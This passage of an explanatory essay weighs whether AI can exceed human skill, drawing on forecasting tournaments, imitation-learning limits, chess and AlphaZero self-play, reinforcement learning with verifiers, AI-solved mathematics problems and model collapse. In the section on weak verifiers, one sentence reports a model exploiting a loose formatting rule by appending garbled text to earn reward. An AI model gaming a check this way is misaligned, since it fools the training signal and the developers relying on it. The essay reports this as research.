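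If the answer to a yes-or-no question turns out to be yes, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability). A negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages:

| Tournament | Bot team's average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
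| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a single question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means about 0.3% lower. Neither of the 2026 gaps was statistically significant, so the professionals' small lead could have been luck. The best professionals still had an edge in the summer, when four of the ten outscored every bot, down from nine in the spring.

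In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times cautions that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best and that the questions look only about four months ahead. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares recent tournament successes to exhibition results. But he no longer believes that AI is far behind the best human forecasters. He thinks its main advantage is thoroughness, since it can do a week of human research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. If he is right, AI has improved partly by making better use of existing records, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest.

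A second test, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human score is not updated. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

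Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price before they answer, so anyone can do well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had done worse than the price they were given. None had clearly beaten it after he allowed for the number of comparisons, though the superforecasters' median and one AI system came closest. This fits the idea that market prices already reflect most of what anyone can work out from public information, although the test may be too small to detect a modest advantage.

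So far, the results are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because AI has caught up with trained people but has not clearly passed them. This is only weak evidence of a ceiling, since a system on its way to overtaking people would also be level with them for a time. The bot team went from −20 to nearly zero in about a year. If it stays there for several more seasons while the underlying models improve, a ceiling will look much more likely. A large and lasting lead over people would refute the prediction.

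Even a plateau in forecasting accuracy might reflect a lack of information rather than a limit on what is knowable. Forecasting bots and professional forecasters read many of the same public sources, and new sources could help both. Mantic, a British company, already gives its system data from behind paywalls, and people can collect information that nobody has published.

Some errors also look avoidable. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that leading human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would that year solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. Forecasters who keep erring in the same direction should be able to correct for it. But some experts treat these misses as a single mistake about AI, repeated across many related questions, and don't expect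 a lasting pattern.

Tournaments also provide little evidence of how well AI can predict the effects of a decision. If a government raises a tax, nobody can observe what would have happened to the same economy without the increase. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, meaning questions about how likely one event is if another happens. Its researchers are now using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study cause and effect. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the results differ. However, skill at predicting a game may not carry over to real economies.

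## The view that a model can only match the people it learned from

One possible reason why AI forecasters have not clearly passed skilled people is that a language model learns by imitating what people wrote, and an imitator can at best be as good as the people it imitates. If so, the same limit would apply to far more than forecasting.

### Why imitation seems to stop at human level

An LLM in training gives a probability to every possible next word. Its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, so a word it rated at 50% costs 1 bit and a word it rated at 1% costs about 6.6 bits. Suppose the training text comes from a pupil who answers 7 × 8 with 56 six times out of ten and with 54 the other four. A model that gives exactly those probabilities pays an average of

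0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 1.32 ≈ 0.97 bits

A model with better arithmetic might give 99% to 56 and 1% to 54. Its average loss would be about 2.67 bits, because each of the pupil's mistakes adds a large loss. The pupil's own probabilities give the lowest average loss, so training pulls the model back towards the pupil's errors.

A model trained on many pupils' answers gets the lowest penalty by matching how often, on average, they give each answer. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that such a model never outscores the best pupil, provided that every pupil answers the same questions equally often. If three pupils score 50%, 60% and 70% on a test, a perfect copy of their average scores 60%. A larger network, or more text from the same pupils, only brings the model closer to that score.

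*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, an essay by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023), offers a popular version of the argument. It begins with a photocopier at a German construction company. A floor plan listed three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three 14.13, because the copier saved space by storing similar-looking patches only once. Chiang compared ChatGPT to a compressed picture of the web, which keeps the gist and loses the exact wording. A blurred copy would seem to hold nothing that the original lacked, though Chiang did not try to prove that models must stop at human level.

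Patel put the argument more directly in March 2023, when he asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, whether predicting the next word could do more than match human performance. People have continued to hold the view despite later changes in training, such as rewarding answers that people rate highly. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes readers' objection that these methods only add layers to a machine that still basically predicts the next word. It replies that people also predict what they will sense next, so calling either one a predictor does not settle what it can do.

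Some researchers also argue that a model trained purely by imitation would copy what people had learned but not their ability to learn more, because its parameters stay fixed once training ends. A person working on a hard project keeps learning for months.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Sutskever rejected the claim that a model trained to predict what people write cannot surpass them. In a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he imagined a model reading a detective novel with a complicated plot and predicting the culprit's name just before the detective announces it on the last page. A novelist can choose the culprit first and plant clues to fit, but the model has only the clues, so to predict the name reliably it must work out who did it.

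*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives a starker case. The web probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Whoever made the list could pick 83 and 97 and multiply them, but a model has to factor 8,051 to predict what follows it. A computer can instantly multiply primes hundreds of digits long, but nobody has a practical way to recover them from the product.

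More ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. Scientists write up a result after seeing it, while a model must predict it from what came earlier in the paper. A rapper may spend an hour writing verses that the model has to predict as it goes. Predicting exactly which error someone will make can take more than human skill, because it requires a detailed understanding of that person. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who can play an error-prone character without being equally error-prone herself.

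These examples show that training can keep rewarding improvement beyond human ability, but not that any model exceeds it. Yudkowsky accepts that GPT will not factor large numbers. A model can treat the digits as random instead. It can also predict the ending of a detective novel without solving the mystery, for example by learning from an online review that gives it away. Some readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* agreed that the prediction task leaves room for improvement beyond human ability, but objected to its stronger claim that the task is harder than being a human. One pointed out that the tasks people face leave such room too, since a more intelligent person would do better at them.

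A model's answers may also not show how well it predicts. If most people get a question wrong, a perfect predictor of their writing will usually get it wrong too. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2023) imagines a model that has found a pattern in astronomical records that no astronomer has noticed. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, the model would repeat the mistakes an astronomer would make, but if given the opening words of an observation report for that date, it would use the pattern and give the correct position.

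Sutskever suggested asking a model what a person with great insight and ability would do, even if no such person exists. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said the model could extrapolate from data on ordinary people, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". He offered no test of this. In a second interview with Patel, in November 2025, he said that language models do not generalise well enough.

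### Chess models trained below a rating ceiling

Chess ratings measure the skill of both people and models, so researchers can use chess to test whether a model can play better than the people it learned from. Zhang and colleagues took about a billion human games played on the website Lichess in 2023 and made three training sets, with player ratings capped at 1000, 1300 and 1500. They trained a transformer with 50 million parameters on each.

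The models received only the text of each game's moves and result, not the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 100 games against the chess program Stockfish at each of three levels, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move within five attempts.

The results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses moves from its probabilities. At temperature 1, the model plays each move with the probability it assigns to that move. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives two moves 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 69% and 31%, and a temperature of 0.1 changes them to 98% and 2%. Near zero, the model almost always plays the move with the highest probability.

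| Highest player rating in the training games | Model's rating at temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | about 1450 to 1500 |
| 1300 | about 1500 |
| 1500 | no gain above the ceiling |

The first gain is large, since under the standard rating formula a player rated 450 points above an opponent can expect to score about 93% against them. The gains appeared only at low temperatures, as expected from the proof about exact copies.

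Low temperature helped most in a small number of positions. In games by the model with the 1000 ceiling, it raised Stockfish's average estimate of the chance of winning from 37.8% to about 40%, and in some positions by more than five percentage points. Weak players often play reasonably until one serious blunder, so a model that avoids a few blunders can gain many rating points.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model with the 1500 ceiling did not improve because its training games were less varied. In positions common enough to compare, players' choices varied most in the set with the 1000 ceiling and least in the set with the 1500 ceiling. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. This fits the results, but their comparison leaves out most of the middle game, where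 positions rarely repeat. They also did not vary diversity separately from skill, so something else about stronger players' errors could explain why the model did not improve.

### Which errors cancel in a vote

A model that always picks the most probable move in effect takes a vote among the players it learned from. Suppose 100 players face the same position, with one best move and 40 others. Twenty players find the best move, and the other 80 go wrong independently, so about two players choose each wrong move. A model that learns these choices gives the best move a probability of 20% and each wrong move about 2%. At temperature 1, it finds the best move one time in five, the same as a randomly chosen player. Near temperature zero, it picks the most probable move, so it finds the best move every time.

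Now suppose that 30 of the players fall for a capture that loses the queen, 20 still find the best move, and the remaining 50 spread their votes across other moves. The capture wins the vote by 30 to 20, so a model near temperature zero plays it every time and does worse than a randomly chosen player. Adding players with the same weakness doesn't help, because among 10,000 of them the capture would still win by about 3,000 votes to 2,000.

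Cunningham makes a similar point about averaging numerical estimates. If two people guess that a 100-metre tower is 90 and 114 metres tall, their guesses are wrong by 12 metres on average, but the mean of the guesses is wrong by only 2. If they guess 110 and 114 metres, the mean is wrong by 12 metres, which is no better than their average error.

### Specialists, combined knowledge and unspoken judgement

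In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested voting and two other ways for a model to outperform its sources. They created simulated experts who wrote about a network of invented people, places and other things, so the models could not have seen the facts before. In the voting test, each of 100 experts was right about only a fifth of the facts, and their errors were independent. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained on their writing and answered over 80% of questions correctly at low temperature, but at temperature 1 it was only about as accurate as a single expert.

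A model can also take each answer from the people most likely to know it. People who write about fish tend to know about fish, so a model that predicts their writing will sound like a specialist. Abreu and colleagues gave each expert correct knowledge of as little as 1% of the facts and had the experts write mostly about what they knew. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate. Zhang and colleagues' proof does not rule this out, because it assumes that every source answers the same questions equally often. The method fails on subjects where the least informed people write the most, and Cunningham suggests that conspiracy theories may be one such subject.

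Combining facts from different experts proved harder. Abreu and colleagues asked a larger model questions that required two linked facts, such as where a certain book's author was born, when no single expert knew both. The model had learned nearly all the individual facts, but it answered only 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. More varied wording in the training text raised its score to 37%. When the model could write out the intermediate step, its score rose above 60%, because each step was then a question that some expert could answer.

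Cunningham also considers knowledge that people use but cannot put into words. Many people can recognise a good summary more easily than they can write one. He cites an experiment in which a model trained on people's ratings of summaries produced summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time. He cautions that the human writers may have had different goals from the raters. The experiment also went beyond strict imitation, because the model learned from the ratings which outputs were better.

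A better prior might let a model outperform the people it learned from, as in the example of Venus. In 2023 Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had done so for this reason. But he found a precedent in research from the 1950s, which showed that simple statistical formulas could beat experts at clinical judgements based on a few measurements.

### What all the sources lack

Cunningham separates beating the best person overall from beating whichever person is best on each question. A model can beat the best person overall by voting or relying on specialists, since no individual is best at everything. But on questions with a single right answer, these methods cannot beat the person who is best on that question, because they only return answers that some source gave. Zhang and colleagues say their results provide no evidence that a model can produce new solutions that a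 human expert could not.

Combining knowledge can produce an answer that no source had, as when Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's disease. But the data must already contain the separate facts. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not cover discovering a skill that none of the sources has.

People record things they do not understand, as astronomers did with Mercury's orbit before Einstein. Such records reflect the planet's motion as well as the astronomers' ideas about it, and a model that learns to predict them learns from both. On questions like this, what the model can infer depends on what the observations can determine, and may go beyond what people understood at the time.

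Records of human choices may contain much less evidence of this sort. The three chess models learned only from the moves of fairly weak players and the results of their games, and none reached a rating much above 1500. Other transformers have reached grandmaster strength by learning from position evaluations by Stockfish, a far stronger player, and some programs learn by playing against themselves, without any human games.

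## The view that AI can produce the data it lacks

A chess program that plays against itself generates its own training examples, and the rules of chess determine who won each game. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI in general should rely more on this kind of learning. David Silver led the development of AlphaZero, the best-known program of this kind, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They expect AI developers to use up the human-made data that can still improve a strong model. A model's own experience does not run out, and that experience improves as the model does, because a better player produces better games.

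Silver and Sutton agree that imitation alone probably cannot take AI far beyond human ability, since human data does not contain discoveries that people have yet to make. They think human ratings impose a similar limit. If an expert scores a proposed experiment before anyone runs it, the model cannot learn to prefer an idea that the expert undervalues. They would instead use grounded rewards, which are signals from the consequences of an action, such as exam results for a tutoring system or tensile strength for a system that designs materials.

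They support this with a thought experiment. A model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. They argue that people moved past each way of thinking by running experiments and revising their ideas. Mercury's orbit is a partial exception, since the observations were already on record.

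### How the loop works

In learning with a verifier, the model proposes several answers to a problem, and the verifier checks each one. Training then makes the answers that passed more likely and those that failed less likely, and the process repeats with the improved model.

Suppose a language model makes eight attempts at a problem and one is correct. A common method, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, then compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

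advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct attempt has an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong attempt about −0.38. Training raises or lowers the probability of the words in each attempt in proportion to that attempt's advantage. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

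The model can learn from this training text, even though it wrote all of it, because the verifier's results show which attempts were right. A model that answers correctly one time in ten can write 1,000 answers, and the 100 or so that pass make a far more accurate training set than the full 1,000. Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding one, as with the prime factors of a large number.

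Training against a weak verifier can teach a model the wrong behavior. A verifier that checks only the final answer also rewards faulty reasoning that happens to end correctly. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) saw a model exploit a loose formatting rule by adding endless garbled text after its answers. The problem went away when they rewarded only answers that ended properly.

### AlphaZero and the value of exact rules

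AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from records of human games. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself instead. AlphaZero then used a single design to learn Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

AlphaZero starts with the rules of the game and a neural network with random parameters. For any position, the network gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win. A search procedure uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. After each game, training shifts the network's probabilities towards the moves the search selected, and its estimates towards the actual result. The improved network then guides a better search in the next game.

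*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, with thousands of specialised processors generating the games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, so AlphaZero must have been much better at judging which positions were worth examining. Some chess programmers objected that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish, but AlphaZero also won a later 1,000-game match, winning 155 games and losing 6.

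AlphaZero's method depends on exact rules. The program can work out the consequences of any move without a human opponent, and the rules determine who won. It trains on the same game it later plays, so its skill carries over fully. In principle, the rules of chess already imply which moves are best, and AlphaZero used computation to turn some of those implications into skill.

Few problems outside games are like this. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier self-play systems never progressed from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended real-world problems. They hope that systems combining reinforcement learning with the broad abilities of language models will be able to do so.

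### Does reinforcement learning teach a language model anything new?

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model begins by imitating people. Reinforcement learning might then give it new abilities, or it might only make the model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, investigated this with a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, then on average

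pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, the base model solves the easier one 30% of the time and the harder one 2% of the time. After training, the model solves the easier one 90% of the time and never solves the harder one.

| Attempts per problem (*k*) | Base model's average pass@k | Trained model's average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
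| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model succeeds nearly three times as often as the base model on the first attempt. But the base model is ahead by the tenth attempt, because it occasionally solves the problem that the trained model can no longer solve.

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points when each had 128 attempts at a question. In a mathematics competition, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers also read solutions to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had given at least one sound argument for 24 of the 25 it answered correctly.

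The researchers concluded that the base model sets the limit for current methods, but thought longer training or more interaction with an environment might change this. Training a model on a stronger model's written solutions did widen the range of problems it could solve. But this method needs a stronger model, so it cannot explain how the best model would improve.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) replied in *ProRL* that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of problem. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed on every attempt, and improved most on tasks where the base model had been weak.

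Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling pass@k can hide new abilities. If a model succeeds once in eight training attempts, its chance of success is probably around 1/8, so its pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can narrow the range of approaches the model tries on other problems. On two sets of difficult problems, extending training from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

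Some of those gains could be luck. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing it 256 times in a row, and might then solve it on a second test without having learned anything. Another experiment by Chen and colleagues is more convincing. They trained the model only on problems that it had just failed in all eight attempts, using a method that penalises wrong answers even when there is no correct one to compare them with. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's score on difficult tests. The model had no correct answers to copy, but as its usual mistakes became less likely, other approaches became more likely.

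The method developed from this finding raised pass@256 on a 2025 mathematics competition from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is only three more problems out of 30. On three other tests, the change was less than half a percentage point. All these experiments used a single model with 7 billion parameters.

Evidence from a much larger model suggests that both sides are partly right. Tang and colleagues trained a model with a trillion parameters and found that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They describe this as discovery followed by sharpening, but they think the discovered abilities were already dormant in the base model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses mainly to borderline problems, on which training can commit the model to a wrong approach before it tries a rare correct one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can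 Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 when a teacher helps with such problems first, though the teacher's help is outside data.

Models can also learn to combine skills in ways that their training problems did not require. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that a model had to solve both. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs scored 69% on problems made from three parts, compared with 40% for a model trained on the separate problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found similar progress in Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Models learned to handle more numbers than they had trained on but still struggled with some arrangements of the calculation. However, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which answers a model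 gives but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

As of late 2026, the evidence suggests that standard training mostly makes models more reliable, and that training on problems at the edge of their ability can also help them solve problems they couldn't solve before. Researchers have not established how far this can go.

The dispute is partly about what it means for a model to already have an ability. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps, and the base model gets each step right one time in ten. It would find the whole proof about once in 10²⁰ attempts, far too rarely to be useful. If training raises its success on each step to 90%, it will find the proof about 12% of the time. The base model could have produced the proof in principle, but only in the sense that a network with random weights could play a perfect game of chess by luck. Yue and colleagues accept that their test would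 mean little with an extremely large number of attempts, and they rely on results from roughly 100 to 1,000.

### Mathematics, where a computer can check the answer

Mathematics is the science most like chess, because axioms and the rules of logic determine whether a proof is valid. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose core program checks every step. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, worked with such a checker to generate proofs without any new observation of the world. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated another 100 million, according to Silver and Sutton.

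Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches what mathematicians meant. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom mention a problem that refers to the "density" of a set without specifying which definition applies. An AI system disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, while a third version remains open.

Their paper introduces a test drawn from the hundreds of open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 that he considered important and difficult. A solution counts only if it proves or disproves the exact statement in Lean, adds no assumptions and passes a check on a separate system that the AI cannot alter.

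Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports the first results in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). It gave each of five models one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra solved three more with larger budgets and repeated attempts. It solved one of these five problems in all six attempts, but two others only once in three attempts. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

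Nobody had published a solution to any of these problems by August 2026, so Astra could not have learned the answers from its training data. This is strong evidence against the view that a model can only match the people it learned from. However, Adamczewski and Bloom caution that a new solution can still rely on familiar techniques, since experts may have missed a small change that solves even a famous problem. The model has then found a connection within existing knowledge, as Swanson did with fish oil, and a computer can check the solution without a clinical trial.

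The low score may understate the models' mathematical ability, because they also had to write their arguments in Lean. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI notes that the ordinary proof took 18 pages but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a result that nobody had yet written in Lean. Bloom had criticised Erdős problems as a measure of AI because many of the ones AI had solved were obscure and fairly easy, but he and Adamczewski call the unit distance disproof and two other results a watershed.

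Some answers are easy to check without Lean. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when a set of polynomial equations can be reversed. He said he had found it with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anyone with algebra software can test such a counterexample by calculating one determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output.

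It is harder to judge how often such efforts succeed. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced that a model had solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems the model had failed to solve. OpenAI published Lean versions of the proofs, but a valid proof may still borrow from earlier work. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

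In September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Problems. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it released 722 manuscripts written by the same model. Many include Lean proofs, which a computer can check, although people still need to confirm that the formal statements match the original problems. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, so these are unconfirmed until experts have checked them.

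People are slow to check AI-written mathematics. In the second round of First Proof, a test built from problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, thirty referees read 39 AI submissions. Adamczewski and Bloom report that seven of the ten problems had at least one submission that passed. The organisers would need to repeat this refereeing for every new system.

### What happens without a check

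AI-generated text is already entering the data future models will learn from. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April. Most writing outside mathematics has no verifier.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested an extreme case. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later models became worse at predicting real text. By the ninth generation, the model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours when given a prompt about medieval buildings.

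Rare cases tend to disappear first. If a word makes up 1% of a text and the next model learns from a sample of 100 words, there is a 37% chance that the sample will not include it. A model that learns only from that sample cannot reproduce the word, and neither can its successors. A larger sample makes this loss less likely in any one generation, but even rarer words can still be lost.

Keeping the original data largely prevents model collapse. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in every generation, performance declined much less. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues added each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing that data, and performance did not keep falling.

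They also proved a version of this for linear regression, a simple method that fits a straight-line relationship. If each generation replaces the data, the errors add up, so after *n* generations the error is *n* times as large as after the first. If the data accumulate, the output of generation *i* makes up only about 1/*i* of the total, and it adds at most 1/*i*² as much error as the first. The sum of these terms has a limit, however many generations follow:

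1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

Keeping the original data holds the error below about 1.64 times its original level, but it does not identify which of the model's new statements are true.

### Laboratories as verifiers

Experiments can also check a model's proposals and supply observations that no existing record contains. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described an example in *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). Cell-free synthesis makes proteins with material extracted from cells instead of living cells, and its cost depends on the amount of each ingredient in the mixture. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, Ginkgo's automated laboratory made and measured them, and the model used the results to plan the next round.

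Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures and reduced the cost of making one fluorescent protein by 40%, from $698 to $422 a gram. However, both companies had an interest in the outcome, and the result covers only one protein. People still had to prepare and load the ingredients.

AlphaZero played about 44 million games in nine hours of chess training, more than 1,200 times the number of mixtures the laboratory tested. A faster model could plan the next round sooner, but the reactions would still take hours. Robots can run thousands of reactions side by side, which helps when each one is short and cheap. They cannot do the same for a trial of Robin's proposed eye drug, because researchers would have to follow patients long enough to see whether their sight declined more slowly.

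## What mathematics says data can and cannot determine

AlphaZero's games against itself and the laboratory's 36,000 protein mixtures both gave a model new training data. The laboratory got its data by observation, whereas AlphaZero computed its games from rules it already had. Two standard mathematical results seem to imply that such computation cannot teach a model anything new.

### Why processing seems unable to add information

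Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Suppose someone flips a fair coin out of sight, and a witness who is right 90% of the time reports the result. Before the report, the uncertainty about the coin is 1 bit. Afterwards, about 0.47 bits remain on average, so the report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the coin.

By the data processing inequality, no processing of the report can raise this figure. If *W* is the source, *X* is the data that someone collected from it, and *Y* is anything computed from *X*, then

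*I*(*Y*; *W*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *W*)

where *I* is the mutual information. Someone could copy the report a thousand times or train a neural network on it, and the result would still carry at most 0.53 bits about the coin. A second witness, equally reliable but with independent errors, would raise the total to about 0.74 bits, because that witness also saw the coin.

A similar result holds for individual strings of data. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* and stops. A million digits of π have a low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can calculate them. A million random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. If a program *f* turns *x* into *f*(*x*), then

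*K*(*f*(*x*)) ≤ *K*(*x*) + *K*(*f*) + *c*

where *c* is a small constant. The reason is simple: joining the shortest program for *x* to the program *f* gives a program that prints *f*(*x*), and the shortest such program cannot be longer than this one.

Suppose a 100-kilobyte program contains the rules of chess, AlphaZero's training procedure and the seed for its random numbers, and the trained network takes up 100 megabytes. Running the program produces the network, so the network's Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 100 kilobytes, and by this measure training added no information.

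The same reasoning applies to synthetic data. A computer usually chooses a language model's words with a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a short number, called a seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The synthetic text is therefore a fixed function of the model, its prompts and the seed, so it cannot contain more information than they do. Yet training greatly improves AlphaZero's play, and synthetic data often improves language models.

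### What changes with limited computing power

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trace the conflict to both results' assumption that whoever receives the data has unlimited computing power. Such a recipient would have no use for AlphaZero's network, because they could work out the best move in any position from the rules. A recipient with limited computing power can't do that, so the trained network is useful to them even if they already have the rules.

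Pseudorandom numbers show how much the randomness in data can depend on the observer's computing power. Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. Anyone who could try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds could find the right one and describe the whole sequence in 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that if the generator is secure, nearly every bit is unpredictable to an observer whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length. For that observer, a deterministic calculation has created almost a million bits of randomness. Cryptographers believe that secure generators exist, but nobody has proved it.

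Extra randomness does not help a learner, so the researchers separate the structure that a learner can absorb from the part that stays unpredictable. They consider every program *P* that can assign probabilities to the data *X* within a time limit *T*, and choose the one that minimises

(length of *P* in bits) + (expected value of log₂ 1/*P*(*X*))

Epiplexity is the length of the chosen program, and time-bounded entropy is the average number of bits still needed to specify the data using that program's probabilities.

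| Program | Length in bits | Bits left to specify | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as a coin flip | 50 | 10,000 | 10,050 |
| Uses the main patterns | 1,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| Uses the main and rare patterns | 3,000 | 5,500 | 8,500 |
| Simulates the process behind the data | 200 | 100 | 300 |

If the simulation takes longer than the time limit allows, the program that uses the main patterns has the lowest total, so epiplexity is 1,000 bits and time-bounded entropy is 6,000 bits. For a learner with enough computing power to run the simulation, epiplexity would be 200 bits and time-bounded entropy 100 bits. The limited learner therefore needs a longer program than the one that describes how the data came about.

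Nobody can search through all possible programs, so the researchers train neural networks and estimate epiplexity from their loss, the penalty for poor predictions. A rough estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. This area is small if the loss drops immediately or never drops, and large if it keeps falling over a long training run. A more rigorous method, which tracks the gap between a teacher and a student network, typically gives an estimate several times smaller, but the two methods ranked datasets similarly.

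### Experiments with simple rules

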